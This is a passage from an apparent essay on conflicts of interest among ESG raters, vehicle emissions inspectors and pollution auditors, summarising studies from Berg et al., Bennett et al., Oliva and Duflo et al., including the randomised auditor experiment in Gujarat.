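Berg and colleagues compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Agreement was lowest on governance, at 0.30. A separate measure of reliability across all six raters was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The results for 2017 were very similar.

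If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two raters is 0.54, a company that one rater places 1.5 standard deviations above average, in roughly its top 10%, has about a one in six chance of being below average with the other. An investor who wants to own the highest-rated companies would end up with quite different ones depending on which rater it subscribed to.

To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then estimated how much weight each rater implicitly gave to each category, and could reproduce the original ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

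| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Both raters cover labour practices, but one uses staff turnover and the other court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater covers lobbying and the other doesn't | 38% |
| Weight | Both cover lobbying, but one counts it for more | 6% |

Differences in scope and weight, which reflect raters' priorities, account for 44% of the disagreement. Only three of the six raters had any indicator for taxes, and leaving taxes out is a choice about what responsibility means. The other 56% is not all error, because raters' priorities can also affect how they measure the same thing. A rater who counts court cases may think that breaking labour law is what matters, while one who looks at turnover may care more about whether people want to stay.

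Other patterns in the same data are better evidence of error. Raters didn't always agree closely even on facts in the public record, such as whether one person is both chair and chief executive. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect: a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others. After accounting for the company and the category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Different aims wouldn't easily produce that pattern, since a rater's views on water policy give it no reason to think better of a company's board. A more likely cause is how raters organise their work, for instance if the same analyst scores a company in every category.

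A halo effect makes a rating look better supported than it is, because readers may take high marks in ten categories as ten pieces of evidence when the marks partly reflect one favourable impression. Adding more indicators from the same rater won't remove the error, but consulting other raters might. If all six raters were trying to measure the same quality and made independent errors, a correlation of 0.54 between their ratings would mean that 54% of the variation in each rating reflected that quality. Averaging all six would raise this to 88%. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach, treating disagreement as noise that statistical methods can correct. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also conclude that the scores contain a signal, especially for the relationship with stock returns.

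Where raters have different aims, though, their average mixes priorities in a way that perhaps no investor would. Berg (2025), in a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, expects disagreement to persist because ESG has no single measurable outcome. He thinks standard rules for what companies disclose would help, but rules for how raters interpret those disclosures could hinder innovation. Berg, Jay and colleagues add that a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure and give companies a clear target to manipulate. Forcing raters to agree could also hide errors that comparing their ratings now reveals.

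### Conflicts that remain when investors pay

In 2019 Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings arm of RobecoSAM. Investors still paid for most ESG ratings, but the new parent companies of both raters earned credit-rating fees from many of the companies the raters scored.

Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) used the purchases as a natural experiment in *Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings?*. They compared companies that paid the ESG rater's new parent company for credit ratings with companies that didn't, before and after the purchases, using more than 25,000 ratings. They measured each score against those from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, so an improvement that every rater noticed would not count as bias. After the purchases, clients' scores rose by about 17% of a standard deviation relative to other companies' scores, which on a bell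 curve would move an average company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, an asset manager's digest of the study, gives further details that suggest a commercial motive. The scores of clients and other companies had not been diverging before the purchases. Afterwards, the increase was 0.214 points for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships and 0.108 for the third with the weakest. The increase was smaller for companies with more transparent ESG disclosures or more long-term institutional shareholders, where someone would be more likely to notice an inflated score. Both sides also seem to have benefited. Clients with larger increases issued more green bonds, and those with higher scores were more likely to have the same agency rate their new bonds.

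Li and colleagues found that the ESG scores became less informative about later ESG news. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that credit analysts passed useful private information to their new ESG colleagues, which should have made the scores more accurate. Bonsall explained higher credit ratings in a similar way, but the explanation fits the evidence less well here. Still, Li and colleagues have no direct evidence of what happened inside the agencies and can't fully exclude other causes. They also lack an unbiased benchmark, and researchers have criticized two of the three comparison raters, MSCI and Refinitiv.

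The bias was modest, but disagreement between raters would have made even a larger one hard to detect. Suppose two raters' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.54. The gap between their scores for a single company then has a standard deviation of 0.96. If one rater added 0.17 to every client's score, no single score would look suspicious, and an analyst who simply compared the two raters would need about 130 clients before the average gap reached twice its standard error.

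A rater's owners can also create a conflict of interest. A fund company may own large stakes in both a rater and the companies it rates, and high ratings for those companies can attract money into its funds. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) studied this in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, using ratings from KLD, which belongs to the listed company MSCI. They call a company a sister firm if one of the rater's large shareholders also holds a large stake in it. Sister firms received higher ratings from KLD but not from unconnected raters, and the difference grew with the shared owner's stake in the rater. They also found that KLD upgraded companies after a change in the rater's ownership made them sister firms, which makes it less likely that the shared owners had picked better companies.

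According to Mirova, the extra points were concentrated in items that the industry's usual standards treat as financially unimportant. One would expect favouritism in those items because paying investors have the least reason to check them. But Tang and colleagues also found modest evidence that shared owners passed information from the rater to the companies, so some sister firms may have learned which cheap improvements would raise their scores. They consider influence from owners the better explanation but do not claim to have settled the matter, and they caution that they studied one rater over a fairly short period.

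Some raters also license stock indexes based on their own ratings. Investors prefer an index that has performed well, so the rater gains by giving high ratings to companies whose share prices are rising. *ESG ratings of ESG index providers*, by Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, compares MSCI with Refinitiv. According to Institutional Investor, MSCI earned more than 60% of its operating revenue from indexes, while Refinitiv earned less than 15% of its revenue from index licences. Across 1,691 American companies from 2012 to 2019, MSCI gave relatively higher ESG ratings to those with better stock returns, even after accounting for their underlying ESG performance. Institutional Investor reports an effect of 31% for each standard deviation of stock return but doesn't make the baseline clear.

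This is weaker evidence than the study of Moody's and S&P, because the two raters differ in more than their index business. MSCI was the only one of the six raters in *Aggregate Confusion* that separately scored how relevant an issue is to a particular company. A method that gives more weight to financial relevance might favour successful companies even if the rater had no wish to sell indexes. The researchers acknowledged that two raters were too few, and they were adding others, including Sustainalytics.

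Refinitiv had less to gain from indexes, but it changed its ratings for past years, often without announcing the changes. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded its historical scores twice and found that such changes were widespread. Liang (2021), discussing an earlier version of the paper titled "Rewriting History II", dates the downloads to September 2018 and September 2020 and reports that 87% of the scores in the sample had fallen.

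The downgrade matters mainly because it changed how companies ranked against each other. *Is History Repeating Itself?* finds that companies with higher ESG scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data, but finds no such relationship in the original data. An investor testing a strategy on the new data would conclude that following ESG scores had been profitable, although nobody could have followed those scores at the time. A spokesperson for Refinitiv rejected the finding, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. The changes may well have come from honest revisions of method, which would also alter old scores. Even so, when a rater overwrites its old scores, nobody can check what they were unless someone else kept a copy.

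### Whether ratings predict incidents and emissions

A responsibility rating should help investors predict accidents, scandals or pollution. A company can improve its score fairly cheaply by publishing policies and targets, whereas cutting emissions takes real investment. A good score may therefore reflect promises that the company never keeps.

Among the credit-rating clients of Moody's and S&P, higher ESG ratings after the purchases predicted higher greenhouse gas emissions later, according to Mirova. KLD's sister firms with high initial ratings later had worse ESG performance, including more negative news. The researchers already suspected these ratings of bias, so the results don't show that higher ESG ratings generally predict worse performance. Emissions are also an imperfect measure, because a company that sells more green bonds and expands may emit more in total even as it emits less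 per unit of output.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a rater with an obvious conflict of interest. Deloitte's Chinese firm published ESG ratings of every company listed on the mainland's A-share market, starting with the 2020 financial year, while also auditing some of them. *Navigating New Waters* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined three years of these ratings and found no sign that Deloitte favoured its audit clients. Its ratings of those clients predicted violations, environmental disasters and other negative events better than other agencies' ratings, but its ratings of companies it didn't audit were no better than other agencies'.

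This pattern suggests that the advantage came from auditors' access to their clients. Auditors visit sites, review internal files and talk to the client regularly. The improvement was also larger in industries where Deloitte had more expertise. Credit analysts at Moody's and S&P perhaps had less to pass on, since their work concerns a company's ability to repay. Three years of data from one firm in one country can't rule out a small bias, especially with ratings this noisy, but favouritism doesn't easily explain the better predictions.

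Other rating agencies seem to have suspected favouritism. They tended to upgrade companies in the year after Deloitte rated them highly, but gave less weight to its high ratings of its own clients, even though these were its most accurate. Deloitte also won more audit and ESG assurance clients after it began publishing ratings, so it had a commercial interest in them even though they were informative.

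Investors differ in how well they can judge ESG ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (2025) describes a case in which some companies' scores changed only because a rater adopted new criteria for collecting data. The number of individual shareholders in upgraded companies rose by about 26%, while institutional investors barely reacted. The individual investors behaved much like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings. Because the institutions that pay for ESG ratings were better at ignoring a meaningless change, they may put little pressure on raters to protect other investors.

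### What the new rules require

The European Union's first common rules for ESG raters, set by *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, began to apply on 2 July 2026, and ESMA supervises the raters directly. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, raters already operating in the EU had until 2 November to apply for authorisation or recognition. Those that applied can continue operating while ESMA decides, and those that missed the deadline had to stop. Small raters can use a lighter regime for three years.

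The regulation's main remedy for conflicts is to separate lines of business. Guo and colleagues explain that a rater may not offer credit ratings, consulting or statutory audits of financial statements from the same legal entity. It may still offer some other services if it has safeguards that keep them from influencing the ratings. A rater can also use ESMA's application process to request permission to provide benchmarks, the legal category that includes many stock indexes. ESMA has clarified that the consulting ban covers advice on improving an ESG rating but not unrelated work such as tax advice.

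These rules don't fit the evidence especially well. Vigeo Eiris was already a subsidiary when Moody's clients began receiving higher scores, so requiring credit ratings to sit in a separate legal entity would not have removed Moody's interest in those scores. Separate staff and controls might do more. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes detailed rules, published in July 2026, on such safeguards. The ban on audits did not appear in the earlier consultations, and it would prevent the one combination of services that seems to have improved ratings. A legislator could still reasonably prefer the ban, because a conflict of interest can corrupt a later rater even if Deloitte behaved well.

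The United Kingdom is further behind. *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its final rules in November 2026. Raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. The rules cover transparency, governance, conflicts of interest and dealings with rated companies, but do not prescribe a method or a view of sustainability. A&O Shearman's *ESG ratings providers* describes the FCA's consultation draft, which called for information barriers within raters and regular reports to senior managers on conflicts. Under the draft, raters would also have to tell a company how they planned to rate it and how it could report errors.

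Both regimes require raters to disclose more about their methods, which addresses a concern many users share. In FCA research, 55% of users worried about how raters build their ratings and 48% about transparency. Disclosure should help investors find a rater with similar priorities. It will do less to reduce differences in measurement, the largest source of disagreement, unless raters also disclose the data behind each indicator. The British draft, however, let them withhold trade secrets.

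Both regimes apply regardless of who pays. The EU's definition covers a rated company whether or not it requested the rating, and the British rules apply to a rater based in the UK even if it charges nobody. A rater could therefore switch to charging the companies it rates and remain authorised. Lovo and Olivier's model predicts that many will make this switch. There are also exemptions for private ratings, which in the UK include those a company commissions for its own use. This seems to leave room for ratings shopping.

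## Vehicle emissions tests in New York and competition for lenient inspectors

ESG raters can disagree because each decides what counts as a responsible company, but garages that test car emissions must all apply one standard set by the state. If some garages consistently pass more cars than others, and the cars are alike, somebody is applying the standard wrongly. Car inspection is therefore a good place to look for garages competing by being lenient.

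The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many states to test car emissions but lets each state decide who does the testing. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that licensed many private firms, 11 that ran their own stations and one that licensed a private monopoly. New York licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers. Motorists choose one and pay a fee set by the state. In the late 2000s, the fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the state.

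Most of these businesses also sell servicing and repairs, which bring in far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that servicing and repairs for a Jeep Grand Cherokee bring in $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit. If failing the Jeep makes its owner only five percentage points less likely to return, the garage can expect to lose $55 a year in gross profit, at least twice the test fee. The garage could recover some of this by repairing the car it failed, but the motorist can go elsewhere for the retest, and a car that still fails after $450 of repairs can get a one-year waiver.

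### What one more rival does to the pass rate

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 facilities carried out from 2007 to 2010. They measured competition by counting each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. Among similar cars, the pass rate rose by 0.089 percentage points with each additional rival. About 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival made about three times as much difference, and pass rates kept rising until the fifth or sixth rival. They calculate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in a fail if no facility had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

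This is a small effect, but it probably understates what competition does. Nearly half of the garages had no rival within 0.2 miles, but few of them were monopolies, because motorists will drive much further than that for a pass. The study therefore compares garages facing more competition with garages facing less. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Most of that leniency must exist even at garages with no close rival.

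Bennett and colleagues' estimate of the pollution is less convincing. They equate the 39,000 passes with an extra million cars on the road, assuming that each wrongly passed car is among the dirtiest 1%, which emit about 20 times the average. Since 7% of cars fail, the dirtiest 5% are a better guide. Those emit about ten times the average, which would bring the total closer to 400,000 cars.

### Cleaner cars or easier inspectors

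Garages may cluster in places where people drive newer or better-kept cars, which would raise pass rates without any fraud. So Bennett and colleagues compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, neighbourhood and year of inspection. Owners of similar cars could still maintain them differently, so the researchers also looked for patterns that fraud would produce but good maintenance wouldn't.

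The best evidence that competition makes inspectors lenient comes from how the test handles erased codes. In cars built since 1996, an onboard computer monitors the emissions controls and stores a code when something goes wrong. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test, but this also resets several readiness indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. The rules allow two unset indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one in later cars, so erasing the codes works much better on the older cars. Each additional rival garage raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points among the older cars and made almost no difference among the later ones. If the higher pass rate were due to careful owners living near clusters of garages, it would probably appear in the later cars too.

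Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages.

Each additional rival raised pass rates at new garages by about 0.29 points, four times as much as at established garages. A new garage has few loyal customers and can't attract more with a cheaper test, since the state fixes the price. 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year. New garages with no close rivals were stricter than established ones, which suggests that new garages facing competition were lenient because they needed customers, not because they cared less about the rules.

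Garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition causes leniency. Neighbouring garages could also learn tricks from one another, which might explain some of the difference between new and established garages but not why luxury cars gained nothing.

### Motorists who leave and inspectors who adapt

In New York, a failed test made the owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, had found the same behaviour in California. He followed cars tested at 29 firms in Fresno in 1990 and again in 1992, and estimated that a motorist had a 70% chance of returning to the same firm after a pass and a 54% chance after a fail.

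A garage's strictness also drove away customers it had never failed. Regulators did not publish failure rates, but motorists seem to have learned something about them anyway, perhaps from friends and neighbours. Hubbard estimated that an independent garage that failed 24% of cars instead of 16% would lose half of its inspection business. Averaged over all 29 firms, failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm about $98 a month in inspection revenue.

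These are strong incentives, and inspectors seem to have responded to them. When state officials in California tested randomly chosen cars at the roadside, about 40% failed, compared with about 20% of similar cars tested at private firms. Motorists may have prepared their cars for scheduled tests, which would explain part of the gap. However, dealers testing fairly new cars still under warranty were no more lenient than the state. The warranty covered repairs, so the owners had little to lose if their cars failed.

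Employers pass the pressure to be lenient on to individual inspectors. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied 1,104 inspectors in a northern US state who worked for more than one facility in 2003 and 2004. They measured each facility's leniency from the results of its other inspectors, so that a newcomer's own habits couldn't affect the measure. Inspectors who moved to a facility with a pass rate ten percentage points higher raised their own pass rate by about two points. The increase was almost immediate, which looks more like following the facility's policy than a gradual change in the inspectors' ethics.

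The shift of two points out of ten understates the facility's influence, because many facilities had only one or two inspectors at work on a given day, which makes colleagues' results a noisy measure of house policy. At facilities that carried out more than 1,000 tests, the shift was about four points, though large facilities may also supervise their staff more closely. Pierce and Snyder are cautious about cause and effect because inspectors don't move at random, and some may have looked for employers who shared their standards. Bennett and colleagues add that inspectors earn mostly hourly wages and that undercover operations have found few bribes, which also suggests that the garage sets the policy.

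### Why competition has the opposite effect here

Competition usually improves a service because dissatisfied customers can leave, but a garage that competes hard to please motorists will test emissions less accurately. Most motorists want a certificate with as little expense and trouble as possible, and an accurate test of a dirty car means they have to pay for repairs. The repairs mainly benefit people who breathe the air nearby, and they neither choose the garage nor pay it. Credit raters face similar pressure from issuers, but unlike garages, they can argue that a generous rating is an honest opinion.

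Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study of companies in general, which found that those under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates, and that misconduct hurt a company's later sales performance only if it had strong competitors. Customers who disapprove of a company's misconduct can punish it by buying elsewhere, whereas a motorist with a polluting car benefits from an inspector's misconduct.

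Thanassoulis (2022), a theoretical paper, argues that a market with many small firms can still resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Emissions testing lacks both protections, because every garage sells the same certificate, garages in New York all charge the same price, and few people are upset by one more car with faulty emissions controls.

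### Inspectors who cannot sell repairs

Leniency persisted in Sweden despite the obvious remedy of stopping inspectors from selling anything else. Sweden adopted this rule when it ended a state monopoly on car inspections in July 2010. Its inspection stations may not repair cars or sell parts or petrol. They set their own prices, and the regulator visits them and analyses their results. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections under this system and found more leniency where there was more competition. In an earlier version of the study, part of Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, one more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points.

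About 29% of Swedish cars failed, so this is between 1.5% and 3% of failures, compared with about 1.3% in New York. The comparison is rough because the two studies define a local market very differently. The Swedish study also had monthly totals for each station instead of details of each car, so it was less able to rule out differences between cars. But it could follow the same station over time as rivals opened nearby, and the number of stations more than doubled in five years.

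The thesis includes a small model of how this can happen without any repair business. Identical stations stand at equal distances around a circular town, and motorists choose the one with the lowest total cost, including travel and the risk of paying for a retest. A station earns money from retests but loses customers if it fails too many cars. With prices fixed, every station ends up with

failure rate = t ÷ (n × r) − (p − c) ÷ (r − w)

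where n is the number of stations, t is the cost of travelling all the way round the town, p and c are the price and cost of an inspection, and r and w are the price and cost of a retest. Suppose that t is 360 kronor, a retest is priced at 300 and costs the station 100, and the station makes 20 on each inspection. With four stations, 20% of cars fail. With six, only 10% do.

The formula doesn't include the condition of the cars, because the model leaves out both honest inspectors and penalties for dishonest ones. But it shows that a ban on repairs removes only one of a station's reasons to keep a customer. The station still wants the inspection fee, which it can lose to a more lenient rival.

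### Catching false passes

Government-run stations don't need to win customers, but a single test is still unreliable. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015) studies cheating in Mexico City, and its 2012 version cites immediate retests of cars that had just passed. In Phoenix, in a state with government-owned stations, 8% of cars that had passed on the first attempt failed the retest, as did 32% of those that had needed a second attempt. The figures for California were 6% and 20%. Emissions vary between tests, so a car that passes and then pollutes isn't proof of fraud.

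The same caution applies to remote sensing, which measures exhaust as cars drive past a roadside device. In Mexico City, remote sensing measured much higher emissions on the road than the same cars had shown at test centres. Some of that gap could be ordinary variation, but there is also direct evidence of fraud. In 2002, undercover reporters visited seven centres with a car that should have failed, and six sold them a certificate for an extra "tip" of $5 to $40.

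In the usual method, a technician entered the dirty car's details into the computer but took the reading from a clean "donor" car. Because the donor supplied two or more readings in a row, Oliva could look for consecutive results that were too much alike. For each centre, she estimated

reading = γ × previous car's reading + effect of the car's own characteristics + error

where γ should be zero if every reading comes from the right car. Chance alone would have flagged about four of the city's 80 centres, and the test flagged 63. Oliva estimates that 9.6% of car owners paid bribes of about $20.

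Mexico City had limited the number of centres, granting very few new licences after 1997, and it required cameras and carried out unannounced inspections. Cheating was still widespread, although motorists had plenty of choice among the 80 centres. Stopping the cheating might not have been worth the cost. In a simulation in the 2012 version, eliminating bribery and making retests more expensive produced $1.5 million in benefits from fewer deaths and cost car owners $3.7 million. The benefits leave out non-fatal illness, but the comparison suggests that strictly enforcing a poorly designed test can do more harm than good.

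Covert checks also catch few of the garages that cheat only occasionally. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 and, based on these and on complaints, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A garage that falsely passes one in five failing cars has an 80% chance of getting through a single undercover visit. Its chance is even better if it does this only for regular customers, since the undercover inspector is a stranger.

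The largest change in these programmes has been to the test. New York began using onboard diagnostics for newer cars in 2004, which stopped mechanics from manipulating those cars' tailpipe tests. The EPA made the technology one of its main conditions for letting Missouri move testing to private garages. Inspectors in Atlanta still passed 1,400 faulty cars in five months by plugging the equipment into a different car. This is harder than testing another car's exhaust, because the substitute has to be the same make and model.

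Small changes to the test can matter. When researchers at the University of California, Riverside, erased the fault codes from faulty cars, half of the cars could pass if the test allowed two unset readiness indicators, and a quarter could pass if it allowed one. In New York, motorists chose and paid the garage whatever the age of their car, yet competition had almost no effect on pass rates for cars under the stricter limit.

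## Factory pollution audits in Gujarat with randomly assigned auditors

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose the factories' auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The auditors measured the same pollutants as before. New York, by contrast, made its emissions test harder to cheat but left motorists free to choose the garage. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate and that the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

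### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

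The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid under this system reported an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required samples.

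These problems were well known. The regulator didn't trust the reports, so it gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but lost.

### What auditors reported and what the back-checks found

Auditors under the old system often reported particulate readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit and 73% as between 112.5 and 150, close enough to the limit to look plausible. When staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same boiler stacks, they found 59% of readings above the limit and only 19% between 112.5 and 150.

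Pollution readings can bunch just below a limit without fraud. A plant that wants to spend as little as possible on filters will aim for just under 150, and a captured regulator might set the limit where most plants can barely meet it. In either case, the back-check readings would have bunched there too.

Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, while the back-checks were unannounced. This could explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks. But most of the gap disappeared in the reformed system, where plants also knew when to expect the auditor.

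If 100 plants matched these figures, auditors would pass 93 of them, but only 41 would be within the limit according to the back-checks, so at least 52 passes would be false. Even if auditors passed every clean plant, they would also pass about 88% of dirty plants, more than the 80% passed by the lax certifier in the earlier example. A pass would then raise the chance that a plant was clean only from 41% to 44%.

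The audits also hurt clean plants. The back-checks found more very low readings than the audits did, probably because it cost auditors less to write down a number just under the limit than to measure. A plant that had invested in good filters therefore looked much like one that had bought a favourable report.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new four-part system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

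The researchers invited all certified auditors of the relevant class, and more wanted to take part than the study needed. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants. Each plant had to accept its auditor and couldn't dismiss it for an unwelcome report.

**A fixed fee from a central pool.** Each auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever it reported. The money came from funds that the researchers had raised, and it was enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. (Some proposals for assessing AI companies also rely on pooled funds.)

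The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by repeating them, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they could not win clients by being lenient.

**Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

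error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

If the standard deviation is 100 and an auditor reports 140 where the back-check finds 240, the error is −1. The researchers averaged the errors separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. A permanent scheme would need to fix the formula, because an auditor's overstated readings can cancel out understated ones.

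In the honesty condition, random assignment and the fixed fee reduced what an auditor lost by reporting a violation, while back-checks raised the chance of detecting a false pass. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the client. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted the client's business next year would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Even with random assignment, the old price would not have covered the cost of the samples.

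### Fewer false passes and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers measured the auditors' accuracy against back-checks at both groups of plants. They also surveyed the plants' actual emissions about six months after the last audits. They expressed differences in pollution in standard deviations (SD) because pollutants have different units and limits.

| Outcome | Old system | Change under the new system | 95% interval for the change |
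|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of audit passes over back-check passes | 28.8 points | −23.4 points | −31 to −16 |
| Excess of audit readings just below the limit | 27.0 points | −18.5 points | −25 to −12 |
| Auditor's reading minus back-check | −0.30 SD | +0.21 SD | +0.07 to +0.35 |
| Actual pollution in the final survey | 0.08 SD | −0.21 SD | −0.41 to −0.02 |

False passes fell by about 80%. They nearly disappeared for air pollutants, but for water pollutants the pass rate in audits was still about 11 percentage points too high. Some auditors still favoured readings just below the limit. For particulates, 39% of their readings fell in that band, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

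Each year, roughly 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit. The results could be misleading if the dirtiest plants were the ones that didn't submit. After adjusting for differences between plants that did and didn't submit, Duflo and colleagues estimate that false passes fell by 19 percentage points instead of 23.

The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker. The confidence interval barely excludes zero, and a few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because other samples from the same plants were also very high. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

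The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large. This is compatible with a real fall in pollution because many plants were far above the limit. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre in back-checks of plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would leave the average plant at about five times the limit.

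The regulator's penalties help explain which plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An accurate audit was therefore much more likely to lead to a severe penalty for an extreme polluter than for a moderate one, and only the extreme polluters reduced their emissions much. The threat was credible because about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. If a regulator seldom punishes anyone, better audits might make reports accurate without reducing pollution.

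### Which part did the work

The experiment tested all the changes together because 473 plants were too few to measure the effect of each one separately. It still rules out some explanations because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second.

Audit firms that worked at both kinds of plant were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them. The same firms could evidently report more strictly when they had a reason to, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest or more skilled ones. It also didn't come simply from paying auditors more or making them feel observed, since either should have affected their work at both kinds of plant.

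A direct comparison with the back-checks, again within the same firms, gives a less certain improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This is close to the estimate for all firms, but fewer plants had both an audit and a matching back-check.

There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group (standard error 0.09). Reported pollution at these plants had been drifting down during the first year, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to plants cleaning up. Auditors may instead have relaxed once they noticed that a bad back-check had no stated consequence, in which case the pay may have mattered because it added one. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay everywhere at once, so something else could have changed at the same time.

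Back-checks alone may also have made reporting somewhat more accurate. Late in the second year, the colleges began visiting plants in the control group, which the auditors had not expected. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at control plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. The researchers regard this result as tentative. They have no similar evidence that separates the effect of random assignment from that of the pooled fee, so a regulator that adopts only one can't be confident of getting the same results.

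### The cost, and who controls the assignments

The new audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, but the old ones were cheap mainly because they left out the measurements, so their price is a poor standard for judging the new ones. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution. They put the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that the damage estimates behind this figure may not suit Gujarat. The benefits also depend on the finding that pollution fell, which is the least certain of the main findings. The cost estimate leaves out the expense of running the new equipment.

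A harder problem is that random assignment shifts control over the choice of auditor from the plant to whoever runs the draw. In the experiment, researchers with no stake in the plants ran it. In a permanent scheme, officials would run it every year, giving plants time to learn whom to lobby or bribe. A public draw would help, because outsiders could check that it was random. Back-checkers are harder to protect from corruption, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that these checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

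Frequent reassignment can also be wasteful when auditors need a long time to understand a client. For financial audits, the researchers suggest assignments of more than a year. Pollution sampling requires less knowledge of the individual plant, so random assignment was relatively easy to try in Gujarat.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

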